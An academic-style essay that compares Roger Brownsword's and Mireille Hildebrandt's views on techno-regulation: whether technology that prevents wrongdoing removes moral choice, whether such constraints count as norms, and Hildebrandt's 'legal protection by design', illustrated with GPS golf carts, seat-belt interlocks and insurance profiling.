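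## Techno-regulation: Hildebrandt, Brownsword and rules that cannot be broken

A court can order an agency to restore a benefit that software has stopped, but it can do less for someone a device has prevented from acting. The British legal scholar Roger Brownsword has written for two decades about what he calls "technological management", techno-regulation that removes the option of disobeying.

One of his regular examples is a golf cart that cannot leave its path. *‘Virtual cart paths’ at Belfry*, in Golf Course Architecture, describes such carts at the Belfry, an English golf resort. When the course is wet, staff map a route on a computer, and GPS control keeps the carts on it. The resort could have put up a sign, but some golfers would have ignored it. It expected the GPS control to let it run carts on more wet days than before.

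### Brownsword's argument from moral choice

Brownsword (2005), in *Code, control, and choice*, separated regulation, which engages people's practical reason, from "code", which bypasses it. Practical reason is the ability to weigh reasons for acting. A sign about wet grass gives a golfer something to weigh, whereas the GPS control works whatever she thinks. Brownsword (2006), in *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, developed the argument, which has four steps:

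1. It matters that people do the right thing for the right reason.
2. People can choose to do right only if they could also do wrong.
3. Some technology removes the option of doing wrong.
4. Such technology therefore removes a moral choice, even if everyone then behaves well.

Brownsword uses Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange* to illustrate why it matters that people do right for the right reason. In the novel, doctors use aversion therapy to stop a violent teenager, Alex, from hurting people. The prison chaplain objects that Alex no longer chooses to be good. Brownsword partly agrees. He claims that choosing to do right, for the right reason, is better than being conditioned to do it. But he denies that choosing to do wrong is better than being conditioned to do right, because people need basic safety before they can lead a moral life.

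To show that this is more than a preference, Brownsword relies on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that anyone who acts for a purpose is rationally bound to respect others who do the same. Someone who acts on this principle then keeps her integrity as a rational being. He admits that Gewirth's argument is complex and contested.

The claim that doing right requires an option to do wrong is easier to dispute. A golfer who would never drive on wet grass stays on the path for her own good reason, whether or not the GPS control is on. The claim is more plausible as an account of how people learn. Brownsword argues that people need real opportunities to harm others in order to develop the virtue of not doing so. *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (Brownsword, 2019) takes a similar example from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who imagines an Athens whose laws work so smoothly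 that the citizens hardly ever do wrong, but cannot explain why their conduct is good.

An argument about learning does not rule out every device, since golfers in controlled carts still have plenty of chances to cheat. Its force depends on how many options technology removes, and which ones. Brownsword therefore compared extremes in the two earlier papers. His "East coast" society relies on a mix of laws, social pressure and markets, while his imaginary "West coast" society prevents all wrongdoing by design. He assumed that the West coast regulators always meant well, to exclude the objection that they would abuse their power. He still could not bring himself to choose the West coast, though he found it perverse to reject a system that guaranteed good conduct.

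His other objection to the West coast is that its citizens have no say in what the regulators design. But this follows from how he defined the West coast, not from the technology. Golf club members could vote for GPS control and choose the route themselves, though they could not then choose whether to follow it on the day.

### From thought experiment to conditions of use

Brownsword looked for a compromise between East Coast code (law) and West Coast code (technological design). One option was for regulators to leave every crime possible and use technology only to detect offenders. He objected that if detection were almost certain, people would comply out of fear and hardly for moral reasons. Moral choice can therefore shrink even when people can still disobey. Hildebrandt similarly concedes that self-monitoring can enforce a norm more strictly than an automatic block.

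Alternatively, regulators might prevent only the gravest crimes by design. This would give people the protection they most need, but remove moral choice where respect for others matters most. Brownsword then imagined protecting the victims instead, with a light, permanent flak jacket that made assaults harmless. Alex could still choose to attack, but Brownsword doubted that anyone would learn to do right from a choice that could hurt nobody. He also considered preventing petty nuisances by design while leaving serious crime to the law, but expected this to have little appeal.

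By 2019, Brownsword had come closer to this last idea, suggesting that a community might keep rules and human officials for the core of criminal justice, partly to preserve a zone for moral development. Elsewhere he now accepts technological management as one regulatory tool among others, subject to conditions. It must not damage the "commons", his term for the conditions that human life, agency and moral development require. The community should debate its use openly, and someone must be accountable when it goes wrong. A device should restrict people no more than the equivalent rule would. The community may also want a human override for emergencies, such as when a golfer's partner collapses beyond the mapped route.

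The GPS carts could easily meet these conditions, but seat belts are a harder case. In 1974 the US Congress rejected a system that immobilised a car unless its occupants had fastened their belts, although the Department of Transportation estimated that it would save 7,000 lives a year. Brownsword cites this as evidence that people resist technological solutions. His argument from moral choice only weakly supports Congress's decision, because fastening a belt teaches people little about respecting others. Opponents of the system appealed instead to the liberty to take risks in one's own car.

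### Hildebrandt's reply

Hildebrandt answered the 2005 paper in her 2008 article. She reads Brownsword as worrying that people who cannot commit crimes are no longer free or accountable. She agrees that governments should not treat technology as a neutral tool for carrying out policy. A resort that replaces a sign with GPS control may protect the grass just as well, but it also changes the golfers' position, because the control applies mechanically to every case.

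She also rejects the opposite attitude, that people should resist technological enforcement for as long as possible. She thinks it assumes that engineers can design a technology in only one way, which inevitably determines what people do. She replies with Ihde's idea of multistability. A cart, for example, could sound a buzzer at the edge of the path or slow down instead of stopping.

One of Brownsword's examples supports Hildebrandt. In 2019 he cited the European Union's plan for speed-limiting devices in new cars as a case of technological management. Under the rules the EU later adopted, drivers can override the devices.

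But multistability does not answer Brownsword where a device removes the option to disobey. A golfer whose cart has stopped cannot drive on, even though the resort could have chosen a buzzer instead. Brownsword does not claim that all technology removes this option, and he places technological measures on a spectrum from soft to hard.

The softer design may also fail to achieve its purpose. In December 2018, Gatwick airport near London closed for two days after someone sighted a drone near the airfield. Some people then called for technology that would make it impossible to fly drones near airports. A warning might turn back a careless hobbyist, but to stop a pilot who meant to disrupt flights, regulators would have to make it impossible to fly there.

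Multistability shows that someone chose the block, usually from several possible designs, and can be asked to justify it. This supports Hildebrandt's demand for scrutiny while engineers are still designing a device. A block may still remove moral choice, however, and she acknowledges that some technologies enforce compliance to a degree that written law cannot.

### Whether an unbreakable constraint is a norm

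The two also disagree about what to call such a constraint. In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), Brownsword describes how a regulator builds its view of what people ought to do into a design instead of stating it as a rule. If golf carts are designed to stay off wet grass, for example, golfers learn only where the carts can and cannot go. Brownsword therefore calls the measure "non-normative", since a norm tells people what they ought to do. His *Law, Technology and Governance* (2025) still divides governance into normative, non-normative and hybrid kinds.

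Hildebrandt considers the GPS control normative because it rules out a type of behaviour. Brownsword adopts her distinction between regulative and constitutive technology and equates the constitutive kind with technological management, so they would classify the cart in the same way and disagree only about whether to call it "normative".

Hildebrandt and Brownsword do differ on one case, a smart home that blocks the washing machine. Brownsword counts the smart home as regulative if the occupants themselves program the block, because he considers whether people chose the constraint. Hildebrandt counts the block as constitutive whoever programmed it, because she considers what it does once it is in place.

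Brownsword's usage preserves a real difference. People can obey or break a norm, and others can criticise them for breaking it, but nobody can praise a golfer for staying on a path that her cart cannot leave. Hildebrandt's usage makes it harder for a government to avoid scrutiny by replacing a law with a device that has the same effect. But the case for scrutiny does not depend on calling the device a norm, since Brownsword demands similar scrutiny without doing so. In *Technological management and the rule of law* (2016), he asked how the rule of law might apply to technological management, and his conditions of 2019 are an answer.

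In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) reject both positions. In their account, a norm expresses what particular people expect of others, and it guides only those who could fail to comply. They agree with Brownsword that a block ends this guidance for users, but argue that the guidance then shifts to other people, such as the designers, owners and regulators of the device. At the Belfry, the golfers no longer decide whether to keep off the wet grass, but the staff who map the route still have to decide what is reasonable. The law can also impose duties on the staff and on the manufacturer. Ződi and Bódig conclude that every form of regulation is normative for some people and non-normative for others.

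This improves on Brownsword's label because it identifies who still has a choice and can therefore be held responsible. His moral concern remains, since the golfer no longer has a choice even if the greenkeeper does.

Ződi and Bódig object to Hildebrandt's view that a constraint nobody issued can count as a norm. They argue that this works only if one ignores designers' intentions and legal duties. They also read her too narrowly, reserving "technological normativity" for technology that excludes people's choices. Her definition also covers devices that merely invite or discourage an action. A stiff accelerator pedal fits her definition, and it could also meet their test for a norm, since drivers can press harder and the regulator expects them not to.

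Their objection therefore applies mainly to unplanned effects. If a faulty cart injured someone, a court might well ask what the manufacturer intended or should have foreseen. Hildebrandt's definition allows this question but lets people identify the effect first. This helps someone who is disadvantaged by a profile that no one meant as a rule, since she may notice the effect long before she learns who caused it.

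Ződi and Bódig also question the contrast between law and code. They argue that legal theorists often treat "traditional law", meaning fields such as crime, contract and property, as if it were all of state law. In these fields people have considerable freedom in how they comply, and courts develop the rules by deciding disputes. But modern states also issue masses of technical regulations, such as safety standards for buildings and vehicles, which control conduct more tightly in advance and leave less room for dispute. Technological management is more like these regulations than like criminal law.

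They are right that technological management is less of a break with existing law than Brownsword's two coasts suggest. But when a state regulates carmakers to control drivers, the legal duties fall on the carmakers. The carmakers can contest the standard because it is addressed to them, while drivers experience its effects and may have no decision addressed to them that they could challenge.

### Legal by design and legal protection by design

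In her criticism of Lessig, Hildebrandt requires that technologies that enforce compliance be democratically approved and that they themselves provide "the means to contest their own application". To win approval, scientists and engineers would have to present their case to the people who will live with the results. She suggests modelling these hearings on the fair trial, in which each side can test the other's claims.

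In her later work, including the 2020 textbook, Hildebrandt contrasts two ways of building law into technology. A system is "legal by design" if it makes compliance with a legal norm automatic. "Legal protection by design" builds people's rights into the system, along with the means to contest its decisions.

Suppose a motor insurer's software links night driving to more accidents and raises the premium of a nurse who drives home at three in the morning. If the law forbids insurers to consider ethnic origin, the engineers could make the software unable to use it. That would be legal by design, but the nurse would still not know why she pays more. Under legal protection by design, the software would also show her how the insurer had classified her and let her object.

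A right to see her own data would not help the nurse much, because the data are correct. Her premium rose because of what the insurer inferred from other people's accidents. Hildebrandt therefore wants to extend the right of access from personal data to the group profiles that companies use to sort people. She calls such rights "paper dragons" unless the technology itself provides the access. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which hide personal data or trace their use, are not enough, so she asks engineers to develop "transparency enhancing technologies" that reveal the profiles.

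One can object that this is techno-regulation too, because the state would be using software to make the insurer comply. In 2008 a reviewer asked Hildebrandt a related question, whether tracking devices on suspects awaiting trial were an example of what she meant. She said no, because such a device only implements a written law that requires suspects to be available for trial. She wanted to build legal protection into the technology that threatens people.

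This reply is not quite sufficient, since software that reveals profiles would also implement a written right. A better reason to distinguish the two is their effect on the person concerned. The tracking device restricts the suspect, while access to the profile lets the nurse do something she could not do before. The insurer can no longer hide the profile, so for the insurer this is techno-regulation. But the insurer can challenge the legal duty in court, and the nurse can use what she learns to challenge her premium.

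Being able to contest a decision does not by itself answer Brownsword's objection. A golfer who can complain the next day about the mapped route still had no choice about following it. She would have a choice only if the resort let her override the control. Hildebrandt's remedy is therefore better suited to unfair or undemocratic constraints than to the loss of moral choice.

It may also be hard to put into practice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to build data protection into their systems. But Brownsword cites the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who expects efforts to build privacy into technology to keep struggling despite this legal backing, because they conflict with powerful business and state interests and because most consumers and engineers care little about them. Hildebrandt also expected major challenges for an industry that thrives on constant monitoring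 and profiling. Access to group profiles would probably meet even more resistance than ordinary privacy measures, because companies would have to reveal the inferences they profit from.
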